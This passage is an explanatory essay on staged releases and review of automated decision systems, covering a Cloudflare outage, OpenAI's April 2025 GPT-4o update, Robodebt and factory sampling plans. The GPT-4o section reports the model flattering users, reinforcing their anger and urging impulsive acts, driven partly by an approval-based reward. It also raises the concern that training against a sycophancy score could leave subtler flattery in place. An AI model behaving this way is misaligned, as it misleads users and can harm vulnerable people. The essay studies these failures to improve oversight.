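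Pope says that customers can live with an occasional bot, and that the serious failure is turning away a real visitor. This matters when comparing an outage with the effect of slower updates. Three hours is about 1/2,900 of a year. If every request failed during one three-hour outage a year, the outage would produce as many wrong decisions as an update delay that caused one extra mistake in every 2,900 requests all year. A small loss of accuracy could therefore outweigh the outage if all mistakes were equally harmful. If refusing one visitor does as much harm as admitting 100 bots, the delay would have to let in a bot in about one request in 29 to do equal damage. Neither Pope nor the December plan estimates how many bots a delay of, say, an hour would let in, but one request in 29 seems high for a delay that short.

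Some of the repairs would also add almost no delay. Checking that each new file is readable, and keeping the old one if it isn't, would have prevented November's crash. Speed and caution conflict only when a file is readable but wrong, because only a trial on real traffic exposes that kind of error. The ten-minute error rate in Brahmbhatt and colleagues' example would be a bad test for such files, because it covers at least two files when they are produced every five minutes, and it doesn't count wrong scores.

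Pope describes running each new version of the model in shadow, then releasing it gradually while engineers watch better measures: the distribution of scores and the results of challenges. If suspected bots suddenly solve more of the challenges, the system is probably mistaking people for bots. At 55 million requests a second, a 1% canary would receive 550,000 requests every second, so even a short trial could expose a large fault. Cloudflare concluded in its December plan that near-instant deployment is useful in many cases but "rarely necessary".

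## The GPT-4o update of April 2025: staged testing that missed the fault

ChatGPT answers people rather than deciding their cases, but its April 2025 update is relevant to automated decisions because OpenAI, the developer, published how each of its release checks had performed. Unlike Cloudflare, whose faulty bot file reached every server without a trial on real traffic, OpenAI tested its update with real users, and they liked the faulty version.

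The fault was sycophancy, a language model's tendency to flatter users and agree with them. The update changed GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model at the time. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. When one user jokingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", the updated chatbot replied that the idea had potential. It also reinforced people's doubts and anger and urged them to act on impulse.

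### The four checks

For each update, engineers test many small adjustments to the training separately, then combine them into one model. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists four checks on the combined model.

| Check | What it covers | Result in April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests | Stored questions on maths, coding, chat and personality | Generally good |
| Expert spot checks | Staff talk with the model at length | Some testers felt its behaviour was slightly off |
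| Safety tests | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | Nothing that stopped the launch |
| Small A/B test | A few users get the new version while the rest keep the old one | Users seemed to like it |

None of these checks measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's published rules for its models discourage it. OpenAI researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, but their work wasn't yet part of the release process. A test for sycophancy was feasible, since OpenAI's competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022. The safety tests mainly covered misuse by people who meant harm, but the updated model could harm people who only wanted advice.

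The order of the checks is uncertain. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times article, draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. It reports that engineers used intelligence and safety tests to narrow many versions to a handful, then tried those on users. A version known internally as HH won, and Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, gave its verdict only after that. If that order is right, the testers were objecting to a version that had already won, which probably made them easier to overrule.

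### Why users preferred the faulty version

An A/B test of this kind is a canary release in which the measurements come from users. OpenAI looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. Employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred HH's answers and were more likely to come back daily. These figures measure approval, and *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research which found that people often prefer well-written sycophantic answers. A user told that a poor business plan is brilliant has little reason to press thumbs-down, and may not learn of its faults for months.

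A bigger test would not have helped, because when the measure favors the fault, more data only make the wrong conclusion more certain. Suppose users prefer the flattering answer in 55% of comparisons. In 100 comparisons, the plain answers have about a 13% chance of winning a majority by luck. In 1,000, the chance is below 0.1%.

The test also wasn't independent of the training, because both measured user approval. OpenAI trains its models partly with reward signals, scores that determine which answers become more likely, and the April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A shop that judged its refund chatbot by customer satisfaction would have the same problem, because customers are happy to receive refunds they aren't owed.

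### Changes that looked good separately

The update combined changes to the use of feedback, to memory (which carries information from one conversation to the next) and to how recent the data was, among others. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose the main signal scores a flattering answer 10 points below a plain one, and each of three changes moves the balance 4 points towards flattery. The flattering answer is still 6 points behind after one change and 2 points behind after any two. After all three it is 2 points ahead, and training starts to encourage it. Engineers who check only which answer wins will find nothing wrong with any single change or any pair. The fault is also hard to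 trace afterwards, because removing any one of the three changes fixes it. An engineer who removes the memory change first could wrongly conclude that memory was the whole cause.

Testing changes one at a time is still worthwhile because it takes little work to remove those that do harm on their own. But ten optional changes can make 1,024 versions, far too many to test, so a team has to test the combination it plans to release. OpenAI did this, and only its spot checks gave any warning. Combining the changes may explain how the fault arose, but the fault got through because the other checks didn't measure it. A graded test for sycophancy might have revealed the problem even earlier. In the invented example, each change narrows the gap by 4 points, which such a test could detect before it closes.

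According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI's teams reached a simpler diagnosis, that training had given too much weight to exchanges users had liked. This could fit with OpenAI's account if the ratings were the largest of several contributing causes.

Even so, user feedback is unlikely to be the only source of sycophancy. Yang and colleagues ran three sycophancy tests on three openly documented models after each stage of training. Before training on preferences between answers, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they were afterwards. This training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. The results suggest that removing users' ratings from training is unlikely to eliminate sycophancy. None of the three was a ChatGPT model, so the study doesn't refute OpenAI's explanation of its own update.

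### The decision to launch

Accounts differ on how clearly the testers warned OpenAI. OpenAI wrote that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing and that some testers were more concerned about changes in tone and style. But a member of Model Behavior told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team thought HH felt off because it prolonged conversations too readily and praised users extravagantly. Three employees said the team opened a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy, which would mean OpenAI had a fairly specific warning.

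OpenAI considered withholding the update because of the testers' impressions, but launched it because users had responded well. It later called this "the wrong call". Willison (2025), commenting on OpenAI's account in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, thought the company's biggest mistake was trusting automated tests and A/B results over the impressions of people who had talked with the model.

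This criticism is easier to make in hindsight. OpenAI doesn't report how often testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out well, which affects how much weight their objections deserve. Suppose one update in ten is bad, and testers object to 80% of the bad ones and 20% of the good ones. Out of 100 updates, they would object to 8 bad ones and 18 good ones, so an update they objected to would have a 31% chance of being bad. That is too low to justify abandoning every such update, but high enough to justify a few days' delay while someone designs a test for what the testers noticed. Good A/B results should reduce the concern only if users tend to like bad updates less than good ones, and they may like sycophantic updates more.

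### From launch to rollback

OpenAI began the rollout on 24 April and completed it the next day. Its *Model Release Notes* described "subtle changes" to the way the model responded. The Decoder reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, praised the new personality but admitted that the model "glazes too much", slang for excessive flattery.

OpenAI then watched early usage, feedback and internal signals for two days. Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo* (2025) recounts that by the weekend users were complaining publicly about the chatbot's praise. By Sunday 27 April the company had concluded that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with each conversation. This was a quick way to reduce the harm, but according to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), changing a system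 prompt affects a model's answers less than changing its training does.

On Monday the company began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours because engineers were trying to keep the service stable. Free users got the earlier version back first, and paying users were due to get it later on Tuesday, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025).

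Close monitoring limited the faulty version's full release to about four days, but it began after everyone already had the update, too late to limit the number of people exposed. If OpenAI had paused at 5% of users for the weekend, about 25 million weekly users would have been exposed instead of 500 million. Those 25 million could probably still have produced enough complaints to reveal the fault, although the smaller group in the A/B test had not.

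Complaints were also a poor guide to the worst harm, because people who believed the flattery had no reason to object to it. OpenAI's investigators were looking for problems such as fraud and foreign influence operations, and the company wasn't yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or distress. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of these people went to hospital and three died. Hill and Valentino-DeVries don't attribute these cases to HH, and some of the harmful conversations began before its release.

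OpenAI restored GG, an update from March that was also too sycophantic. Altman said that "the last couple of" updates had this fault, and in March he and other leaders had already received strange emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as nobody else had. Hill and Valentino-DeVries explain that OpenAI didn't want to lose GG's gains in maths, science and coding by restoring an earlier version. The rollback therefore removed only the sycophancy that HH had added and left hundreds of millions of people with the rest.

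### What OpenAI promised and what it did

In its account of 2 May, OpenAI promised several changes to its release process:

- to add tests for sycophancy;
- to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch, even when they rest on staff impressions and the A/B results look good;
- to give spot checks more weight and sometimes let volunteers try a model early;
- to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

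OpenAI kept its promise to measure sycophancy. Before releasing GPT-5 in August 2025, it scored the models' answers to a fixed set of messages. GPT-4o scored 0.145 and its replacement, gpt-5-main, scored 0.052, where lower is better. OpenAI also added a measure of sycophancy to its A/B tests. In early tests, sycophancy was 69% less common with gpt-5-main than with GPT-4o among free users, and 75% less common among paying users. But OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward signal in training. If training and testing relied on similar scoring, the model may have learned to avoid the flattery that the scoring detected while keeping subtler forms.

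Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI pourrait enfin corriger le plus gros problème de ChatGPT* reports that Transluce, an independent non-profit laboratory, found GPT-5.6 Sol, a 2026 model, less likely to encourage delusions or dependence. This is some evidence that the models improved, but not that any particular release check was responsible.

OpenAI has also added a check that resembles a shadow run. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes removing the old model's last reply from recent conversations and having the candidate model write a new one. The study used about 1.3 million conversations to forecast how often 20 kinds of bad behaviour would occur after release. The median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 in 100,000 might appear as 15 or about 7. The method can't measure behaviour rarer than one in 200,000 messages.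 Because it produces only one reply per conversation, it would also miss a spiral in which a flattering answer changes what the user writes next.

Monitoring after release has led to at least one other quick reversal. In June 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to o4-mini, a smaller model, within a week because automated tools had detected a rise in flagged content. This fault was easier to catch than sycophancy because software was already counting flagged content.

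OpenAI's record on announcing updates is mixed. The release notes now cover many small updates, and in June 2025 they included known limitations for a new voice feature. But the notes for four updates to the Instant models between February and May 2026 list no known limitations. On 10 January 2026 OpenAI reduced one model's thinking time and accidentally lowered another setting. It corrected the mistake 25 days later, and the notes did not mention the January change until then.

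Outsiders can't easily verify the most important promise, that staff impressions can block a launch, because a cancelled update usually leaves no release note. A minor episode suggests that OpenAI does at least act on such impressions. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces its models' increasingly frequent mentions of goblins to a reward signal meant for an optional "Nerdy" personality. That personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but two-thirds of the mentions, and training spread the pattern to responses that didn't use it. Users and employees noticed the pattern, which the company's standard tests had missed. When staff saw it again while testing GPT-5.5 in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, the company added an instruction to suppress it.

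Mentioning goblins doesn't make anyone use a chatbot more, so OpenAI loses little by fixing it. Flattery is harder to fix because it can increase use, which OpenAI still wants. In October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the new, safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that included a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

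## Australia's Robodebt: removing human checks while increasing volume

Robodebt is the popular name for a programme in which Australia's Department of Human Services claimed money back from welfare recipients who seemed to have under-reported their earnings. It ran from July 2015 to November 2019, according to the Australian Public Service Commission's *Part A*, an official account of the aftermath. OpenAI heard from its users within days, although many of them liked the fault. The people Robodebt harmed had good reason to object, but correcting one wrong decision could take months, and by then the scheme was running at full volume. A public inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), later made 57 recommendations.

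The Australian change consisted largely of removing human review, whereas Cloudflare and OpenAI changed what a program did. Human review had prevented errors and let the department see how common they were.

### Officers with payslips, then software with averages

In Australia, a person's entitlement to unemployment or student benefits depends on what they earned each fortnight, but the tax office normally holds only a yearly total. Since 2004 the department had compared these totals with the earnings that people declared. This produced roughly 300,000 mismatches a year, according to *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* (Glenn, 2017), a report by the acting Commonwealth Ombudsman, the official who investigates complaints about the government. Officers investigated about 20,000 of them, choosing those with the highest risk.

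An officer first asked the person for payslips. If none arrived, the officer used legal powers to get payroll records from the employer, then entered the earnings for each fortnight into a debt calculator. The department's guidelines let officers spread a yearly total evenly over the fortnights only after trying "every possible means" of finding the actual figures. The guidelines also warned that averaging over 12 months could give the wrong answer for someone who had worked only part of the year.

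Under the new online system, the software notified the person of the mismatch and asked them to confirm or correct the figures on a website. If they didn't answer in time, it averaged the tax office's total and issued a notice for any debt that resulted. If they entered earnings for only some fortnights, it averaged the rest. Officers had once contacted the employer when someone didn't reply, but the department stopped asking employers for records. Officers still handled answers that the software couldn't accept, but a person who didn't reply could now be given a debt without human review.

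The department expected to handle 783,000 cases this way in 2016–17, about 39 times as many as its officers used to investigate in a year.

### A debt from half a year's work

Suppose a woman earns $26,000 between July and December, the first half of Australia's tax year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the remaining 13 fortnights, truthfully reporting that she is earning nothing. The benefit is $500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar of fortnightly earnings above $100. (These rates are invented, and all amounts are in Australian dollars.) Averaging her $26,000 over the year's 26 fortnights gives $1,000 a fortnight, which would reduce the benefit by 0.5 × ($1,000 − $100) = $450.

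| | Actual earnings | Averaged earnings |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings in each fortnight on benefits | $0 | $1,000 |
| Benefit due each fortnight | $500 | $50 |
| Apparent overpayment each fortnight | $0 | $450 |
| Apparent debt after 13 fortnights | $0 | $5,850 |

Averaging also makes her earnings from July to December look lower than they were, but she received no benefit then, so nothing offsets the false debt. If she never saw the letter, the software would add a 10% recovery fee, bringing the total to $6,435.

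The debt in this example would not have arisen if the employer had reported the correct employment dates. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes averaging over the whole year, but Glenn explains that the software used the period of employment that the employer had given the tax office.

Employers did not always report the correct dates. Ms H, whose complaint Glenn investigated, left a job in November 2010, but the tax office's data showed her working there for the entire tax year. The department sent her a debt notice for $5,874.53. The department already had the right date on file, because it had confirmed her departure with the employer in December 2010.

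Correct dates are little help to people whose hours vary. An expert who reported to the Royal Commission wrote in The Conversation that averaging works particularly badly for students because the academic and tax years don't coincide. Averaging could also understate a debt. The department told Glenn that it had not modelled how many debts were likely to be too high or too low.

### The stages before full volume

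On paper, the department did release the change in stages.

| Stage | Start | Cases | Who worked out the debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | April 2015 | 2,600 | Staff |
| Interim process | July 2015 | 100,000 | Officers, averaging if the person didn't answer |
| Limited online release | July 2016 | About 1,000 | Software |
| Full online release | September 2016 | Over 20,000 a week by December | Software |

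The weekly figure comes from the Royal Commission's report, as reported by LSJ, an Australian legal magazine. At that rate, the department was sending about as many notifications in a week as its officers had once investigated in a year. The department went from 1,000 cases to full release in about two months.

The pilot came too late to inform the decision it was supposed to support. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme dates its start to April 2015, after a Cabinet committee had approved the measure on 25 March, although Glenn writes that the department ran the pilot before seeking government approval. The pilot's final report is dated 25 August, eight weeks after the interim process had begun.

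The pilot's design was also a problem. In the first phase, staff at one site calculated debts before speaking to the person, and staff at the other calculated them during the call. Both sites averaged the yearly earnings, so comparing them could not show how averaging differed from using payslips.

In the pilot, 69.6% of cases ended in a debt, and the average debt was $2,546. The appeal rate was about 2%, below the department's usual rate. But when staff wrote the report, reviewers had decided only eight of the 45 appeals, and they had changed the outcome in seven. Most of these changes corrected slight miscalculations, and people with a good case are more likely to appeal, so these eight appeals can't be used to estimate the overall error rate. Neither can the low appeal rate, because that would mean assuming that everyone who didn't appeal was assessed correctly. Only 40% of people in the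 pilot had contacted the department after the first letter.

Good results from the interim process were also a poor guide to later stages, as with a canary release made up of easy cases. Everyone who responded spoke to an officer who could listen to an explanation and enter the figures, so nobody had to work out how to use a website. Glenn adds that the 100,000 interim cases were generally riskier than the ones that followed, so later mismatches may more often have had an innocent explanation.

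### Why the warnings came late

An error appeared in the department's figures only if the person affected noticed the debt, understood that averaging had caused it, found evidence from years earlier and got somebody to record the objection. Many people did not get through all these steps. Some letters went to addresses that people had left years before, and Ms B, who was overseas, received neither the first letter nor the debt notice. Until 20 January 2017, the first letter did not include the phone number of the team that handled these cases.

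Mr S, a casual security guard, confirmed his yearly earnings online because the total was right. He didn't realise that the software would average that total, and he received a debt of $3,777.43, which later fell to zero. Evidence of past earnings could also be hard to find. The tax office requires people with simple tax affairs to keep records for two years, but the department was asking about earnings from as far back as 2010, and some employers had closed.

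Complaint counts could miss even successful objections. At the end of February 2017, the department had counted complaints from fewer than 1% of the people it had written to. Glenn attributes this to staff often settling cases by reassessing the debt without logging a complaint. The Ombudsman's office received 331 complaints about the system in the five months to March 2017, according to an answer given to the Parliament of Australia. By comparison, 126,571 people received automated debt notices in 2016.

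In about 20% of cases under the online system, the person explained the mismatch and owed nothing, compared with 17% to 26% under the old process. Glenn found this somewhat reassuring. But the online system handled less risky cases, which should have produced more innocent explanations, so the similar share could equally mean that many people with a good explanation never gave it.

Ms H's case shows how long a correction could take even for someone who kept trying. The department first wrote to her on 30 September 2016. She asked for a reassessment after 34 days, a debt collector demanded payment after 63, and an officer reduced the debt to zero after 110. The table applies her timing to an imaginary person who received a letter on the first day of the limited release.

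| Date in 2016 | The person's case | The rollout |
|---|---|---|
| 1 July | First letter arrives | About 1,000 cases |
| 4 August | She asks for a reassessment | Still about 1,000 cases |
| 2 September | A debt collector demands payment | Full release begins that month |
| 19 October | An officer cancels the debt | Full release has been running for weeks |

If the full release had started on 1 September at a steady 20,000 letters a week, about 137,000 would have gone out before this first correction. A formal appeal could take longer. Ms M first heard about her mismatch on 12 October 2016, and 121 days later she was waiting for a review officer's decision.

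Google's rule that a canary release should last at least as long as one job would have required the department to stay at 1,000 cases until the first appeals were finished, which would have taken at least four months. Even then, the department would have had little evidence, because 1,000 cases would produce only about 17 appeals at the pilot's appeal rate.

Checking debts directly would have been much faster. Officers could have taken 100 of the first automated debts at random, obtained the payroll records as they used to and recalculated each one. If a fifth of the debts were wrong, the sample would usually contain 12 to 28 wrong ones, enough to stop a release. Officers had investigated about 385 cases a week under the old process, so checking 100 would have taken roughly a quarter of a week, plus the wait for employers to reply. The sample would also have covered people who never answered.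 Glenn suggested something similar in April 2017, urging the department to test a sizeable sample of debts that included those of people who hadn't responded.

### The Ombudsman's call for smaller steps

Glenn concluded that better planning could have reduced many of the problems, and he called for more thorough testing with users and "a slower, more incremental rollout". He recommended that any expansion be incremental and begin only after the department had evaluated the system and considered how to avoid collecting too much money. He also wanted agencies to provide enough staff to support people while a new system was being introduced. This resembles a temporary increase in review, although the extra staff would mainly have helped people use the website rather than checked the software's decisions.

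The department paused the system in January 2017 and redesigned parts of it. It gave people 28 days to reply instead of 21, sent the first letters by registered post, and had an officer step in whenever someone disputed any part of an assessment. These changes made it easier to object, but the system still applied income averaging to people who didn't object.

The department agreed to all eight of Glenn's recommendations, and in a follow-up the Commonwealth Ombudsman (2019) found "significant progress" in carrying them out. Later that year the government abandoned debts based only on averaging, because the recommendations had not addressed the fault that ended the scheme.

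### A fault in the law

The Royal Commission found that averaging, as the scheme used it, neither produced accurate results nor complied with the Social Security Act. Joel Townsend, a specialist in administrative law, told LSJ that the department can claim back a past payment only if it is satisfied that the person wasn't entitled to it in that fortnight, which a yearly income total can't establish. On that reasoning, an averaged debt has no proper basis even if the amount happens to be right. Releasing the system to only 1% of cases would still have been unlawful in those cases, and testing the software's arithmetic would not have revealed the problem.

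In November 2014, lawyers advised the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, that the proposed averaging did not comply with the legislation. The proposal that went to Cabinet mentioned neither the averaging nor the legal problem. The National Anti-Corruption Commission concluded that one official had intentionally misled colleagues while they were preparing that proposal, and that another had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. Glenn's report is therefore less reliable on whether the system was lawful than on what happened to the people who complained.

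Human checks might have exposed the problem sooner, because an officer with payroll records would have seen case after case in which the average was wrong. But the interim process is evidence against relying on human involvement alone. For a year, officers calculated the debts by hand, and when people didn't answer, the officers averaged their earnings just as the software later would. An officer who applies the same rule to the same data can catch arithmetic errors but not a fault in the rule. The old checks worked better because officers had to look for other evidence. They could fail too, since an officer who reviewed Ms H's case in November 2016 wrongly decided that she had worked all year.

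Appeals eventually exposed the legal fault. On 8 March 2017 a member of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviews government decisions, explicitly found averaging unlawful, and other tribunal decisions had raised similar doubts. According to LSJ, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme found that neither department had a way to review such rulings systematically or pass them on. The scheme continued for another two and a half years, until the Solicitor-General advised in September 2019 that aspects of the averaging were unlawful. The Royal Commission recommended that both departments set up systems to identify important tribunal decisions and bring them to the attention of senior officials, and called for better ways for front-line staff to report problems to managers.

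In 2020 the government zeroed every debt based wholly or partly on averaging, and at the end of that year it settled a class action. LSJ reports refunds of more than $720 million for about 430,000 debts, and almost $112 million in compensation. The New Daily (2023) reported that the government had wrongly recovered more than $750 million from 381,000 people. The government had expected the scheme to collect over $1 billion.

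## Factory inspection: rules for checking more, then less

Australia's welfare department removed its officers' checks and had no rule for bringing them back. Factories have had such rules since 1943, when Harold Dodge of Bell Laboratories published a plan that increases inspection when a defect appears and reduces it after a run of good items. The mathematics of his plan can be used to calculate how long a temporary increase in review will last, how much work it will take and how many errors will still get through.

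### Dodge's continuous sampling plan

The plan, known as CSP-1, is for a production line on which an inspector can class each item as good or defective. It has three steps:

1. Inspect every item until i in a row are good.
2. Then inspect only a fraction f of the items, chosen without bias.
3. When an inspected item is defective, go back to inspecting every item.

Inspectors remove or replace the defective items they find. The factory chooses i and f in advance, so nobody has to decide afterwards how much to inspect. Dodge valued this simplicity. "If you want a method or system used, keep it simple!" he wrote in a recollection published by the American Society for Quality.

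Hryniewicz (2011), in *Acceptance Sampling of Discrete Continuous Processes*, gives Dodge's formulas. If a share p of items is defective, the average number of items inspected before full inspection ends is:

average length of full inspection = (1 − (1 − p)^i) / (p(1 − p)^i)

The formula multiplies the average length of an attempt by the average number of attempts needed. Each attempt at a run of i good items ends with a defect or the i-th good item, and lasts (1 − (1 − p)^i) / p items on average. An attempt succeeds with probability (1 − p)^i, so it takes 1 / (1 − p)^i attempts on average to complete the run. With i = 100 and 5% of items defective, an attempt lasts about 20 items and only one in 169 succeeds, so completing the run takes 3,358 items on average.

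Once sampling begins, it lasts 1 / (f × p) items on average before the inspector finds a defect. Counting every item in the first phase and a fraction f in the second gives the average share inspected:

share inspected = f / (f + (1 − f)(1 − p)^i)

The table shows the results for i = 100 and f = 5%.

| Defect rate | Average length of full inspection | Average length of sampling | Share inspected | Defect rate after inspection |
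|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 105 items | 20,000 items | 5.5% | 0.09% |
| 1% | 173 items | 2,000 items | 12.6% | 0.87% |
| 5% | 3,358 items | 400 items | 90% | 0.51% |

As defects become more common, the share of items inspected rises from 5.5% to 90%, even though i and f stay the same. Runs of 100 good items become rarer, so full inspection lasts longer, and each sampling phase ends sooner.

Customers receive fewer defects from the line with a 5% defect rate than from the line with a 1% rate, because inspectors catch most of the defects on the 5% line. The most defects reach customers when the defect rate is about 2.5%, because the line still qualifies for reduced inspection fairly often and many defects are missed. At that rate, about 1.5% of the items that leave the factory are defective. Dodge called this maximum the average outgoing quality limit, and a factory can choose i and f to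 meet the limit it wants.

The limit is a long-run average, so it doesn't describe the first hours after something breaks. If the line is in the sampling phase when the defect rate jumps, an average of 19 defective items will pass for the first one that the inspector finds, whether the new rate is 5% or 50%. A higher rate only makes them pass sooner. Dodge suggested choosing f to limit the chance α of missing a jump for N items in a row:

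(1 − f × p)^N ≤ α

With f = 5% and a jump to 5% defective, being 95% sure of finding a defect takes about 1,200 items.

### Avoiding overreaction

Under CSP-1, a single defect found during sampling brings back full inspection. Hryniewicz considers this the plan's weakest point, because frequent changes in the amount of inspection are hard to organise. In 1951 Dodge and Torrey proposed CSP-2, under which inspectors keep sampling after one defect and return to full inspection only if they find another among the next k inspected items. With k = 100, a line with a 0.1% defect rate returns to full inspection after about one in ten of these first defects, while a line with a 5% rate almost always does.

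CSP-2 reacts more slowly to a sudden breakdown, so Dodge and Torrey added another rule in CSP-3. After finding a defect, inspectors also check the next four items in a row and return to full inspection if any of those is defective. If half of all items are defective, inspectors will find at least one defect among those four 94% of the time.

Other plans reduce inspection in steps. Under Lieberman and Solomon's 1955 plan, a factory might inspect every item, then half of them, then a quarter, then an eighth, moving down each step only after a run of good items. If it finds a defect, it moves back up one step. In a later variant, it returns straight to full inspection, which is safer if the process may have broken suddenly.

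An American military standard of 1988 also limited how long full inspection could last. If inspectors reached a set number of items without a long enough run of good ones, they stopped inspecting and somebody had to correct the process. The rule is sensible because a factory that finds 168 defective items among 3,358 probably needs to repair its machines.

All these plans assume that defects are normally rare. Many automated decision systems make mistakes in several percent of cases even when they are working as intended. With a normal error rate of 3%, i = 100 and f = 5%, CSP-1 would have people reviewing more than half of all decisions indefinitely. Cumulative sums handle this better. In a procedure that Beattie proposed in 1962, inspectors keep a running score:

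new score = old score + defects in the latest sample − k

The score never falls below zero. If two errors in a sample of 100 are acceptable and four are not, one standard formula gives k = (4 − 2) / ln(4/2), or about 2.9. Successive samples with 3, 5 and 6 errors would raise the score from zero to 0.1, 2.2 and 5.3, and passing a threshold of 5 would trigger more inspection. A sample with two errors would lower the score by 0.9, so ordinary mistakes would rarely add up to an alarm.

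### When extra inspection pays

Inspecting more is not always worthwhile. Let c be the cost of inspecting an item, s the cost of letting a defect through and r the cost of correcting one that an inspector finds. Hryniewicz gives the defect rate at which inspection pays for itself as:

break-even rate = c / (s − r)

If a check costs $2, a missed error $120 and a correction $20, the break-even error rate is 2%. When the error rate is constant and costs rise in proportion to the number of items, the cheapest policy is to inspect every item if the rate is above 2% and none if it is below. Sampling makes sense only if the rate may cross the break-even point. This is a good reason to check more after a change, when the operator knows least about the error rate.

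CSP-1 already returns to full review when sampling finds a mistake, so an operator who also restarts full review after every change does many extra checks on good changes. Suppose a good change leaves the error rate at 0.1%, a bad one raises it to 5%, and people check decisions before they take effect. With i = 100 and f = 5%, restarting full review adds about 100 checks after a good change. After a bad one, it adds about 380 checks but stops the 19 wrong decisions that sampling would otherwise miss before finding the first mistake. At the costs above, restarting is worthwhile if at least one change in seven is bad. If each mistake stopped saves $1,000 instead of $100, it is worthwhile if at least one change in about 180 is bad.

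Hryniewicz recommends that new standards start with sampling rather than full inspection, since checking a good process is wasteful. His argument is strong for a production line that has been running well, but weaker for one that has just changed and where mistakes are expensive.

### Switching rules for batches

Many factories inspect goods in batches, called lots, rather than in a continuous flow. The inspector takes a random sample from each lot and accepts the lot if the sample contains no more than a permitted number of defective items. The best-known American rules, MIL-STD-105E, are in the U.S. Department of Defense's *Sampling Procedures and Tables for Inspection by Attributes* (1989). The department intended them for records and administrative procedures as well as goods. The department has since cancelled the standard, and a 2008 cancellation notice refers users to two others, according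 to an editor's note in Yeung's *MIL-STD-105E Sample Size* (2004). The international standard ISO 2859-1 has very similar rules, which SQC Online's *Switching Rules (ISO 2859-1)* shows in a chart.

Both standards have three levels of inspection. Tightened inspection usually keeps the sample size but permits fewer defects, while reduced inspection uses a smaller sample.

| Switch | MIL-STD-105E | ISO 2859-1 |
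|---|---|---|
| Normal to tightened | 2 of 5 or fewer consecutive lots rejected | Same |
| Tightened to normal | 5 consecutive lots accepted | Same |
| Normal to reduced | Last 10 lots accepted, total defects in their samples within a set limit, steady production, and reduced inspection considered desirable | A running score of at least 30, built up from good lots |
| Reduced to normal | One lot rejected, a borderline sample, irregular production or another good reason | One lot not accepted |
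| Tightened to a stop | 5 lots not accepted during tightened inspection | Same |

After a stop under MIL-STD-105E, inspection can't resume until the producer has taken corrective action, and it resumes at the tightened level.

Suppose inspectors check 80 items from each lot, allowing up to two defective items under normal inspection and one under tightened inspection. If 3% of items are defective, normal inspection accepts 57% of lots and tightened inspection accepts 30%. The chance that five lots in a row pass tightened inspection is then about 0.3%, so a factory with that defect rate is unlikely to return to normal inspection by luck. If 1% of items are defective, the chance is 35%.

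Only the first inspection of a lot counts towards these switches, so a producer can't improve its record by resubmitting a rejected lot until it passes. At Google, by contrast, an engineer who kept retrying a bad release could eventually make its fault look normal. The standard also applies the switching rules separately to critical, major and minor defects. A refund system could do the same, so that a few badly worded letters wouldn't trigger the response meant for payments to the wrong people.

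Under MIL-STD-105E, inspectors start at the normal level, even for a new product. They return from reduced to normal inspection when production becomes irregular, but move to tightened inspection only after lots fail. A software team that followed this standard would return to its ordinary level of review after a change and go higher only if reviewers found too many mistakes.

A run of accepted lots also doesn't show that anyone has fixed the cause of the earlier failures. The U.S. Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-1916* therefore requires a factory to have five lots in a row accepted and to correct the cause of the defects before it leaves tightened inspection. This matters for software, where a fault may go unseen because the cases that trigger it have stopped arriving.

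### Extra inspection at a launch

Car makers require suppliers to increase inspection before anything has gone wrong. General Motors' *GM Customer Specifics* (2007) requires suppliers to follow a procedure called GP-12, Early Production Containment. Ford and others call this period of extra inspection a safe launch. According to FlowFuse's *Safe Launch* (2026), the supplier adds inspections to its normal controls from the first production shipment, and the period ends only when the customer says so. It usually follows the customer's formal approval of the part, so even a part that has passed its tests gets extra checks.

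Nexteer's *Supplier Containment Instruction* (2022) requires the car-parts maker's suppliers to carry out extra inspection when they start making a new product and after any change that needs the customer's approval. The period lasts at least 90 production days, though Nexteer's engineer can revise it. Suppliers check the most important features of every part, or an agreed sample if checking every part isn't possible. They must also name a person responsible, plan what to do if they find a defect, and put a green dot signed by a senior manager on each shipping label. A fault found in a pilot run restarts the 90 days.

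Nexteer also expects a temporary increase in inspection after a strike, a holiday shutdown, a power cut, a major equipment repair or a significant change in the workforce, even though none of these changes the part's design. An operator of an automated decision system could keep a similar list of events, such as a new model version from the provider or a sudden change in who applies.

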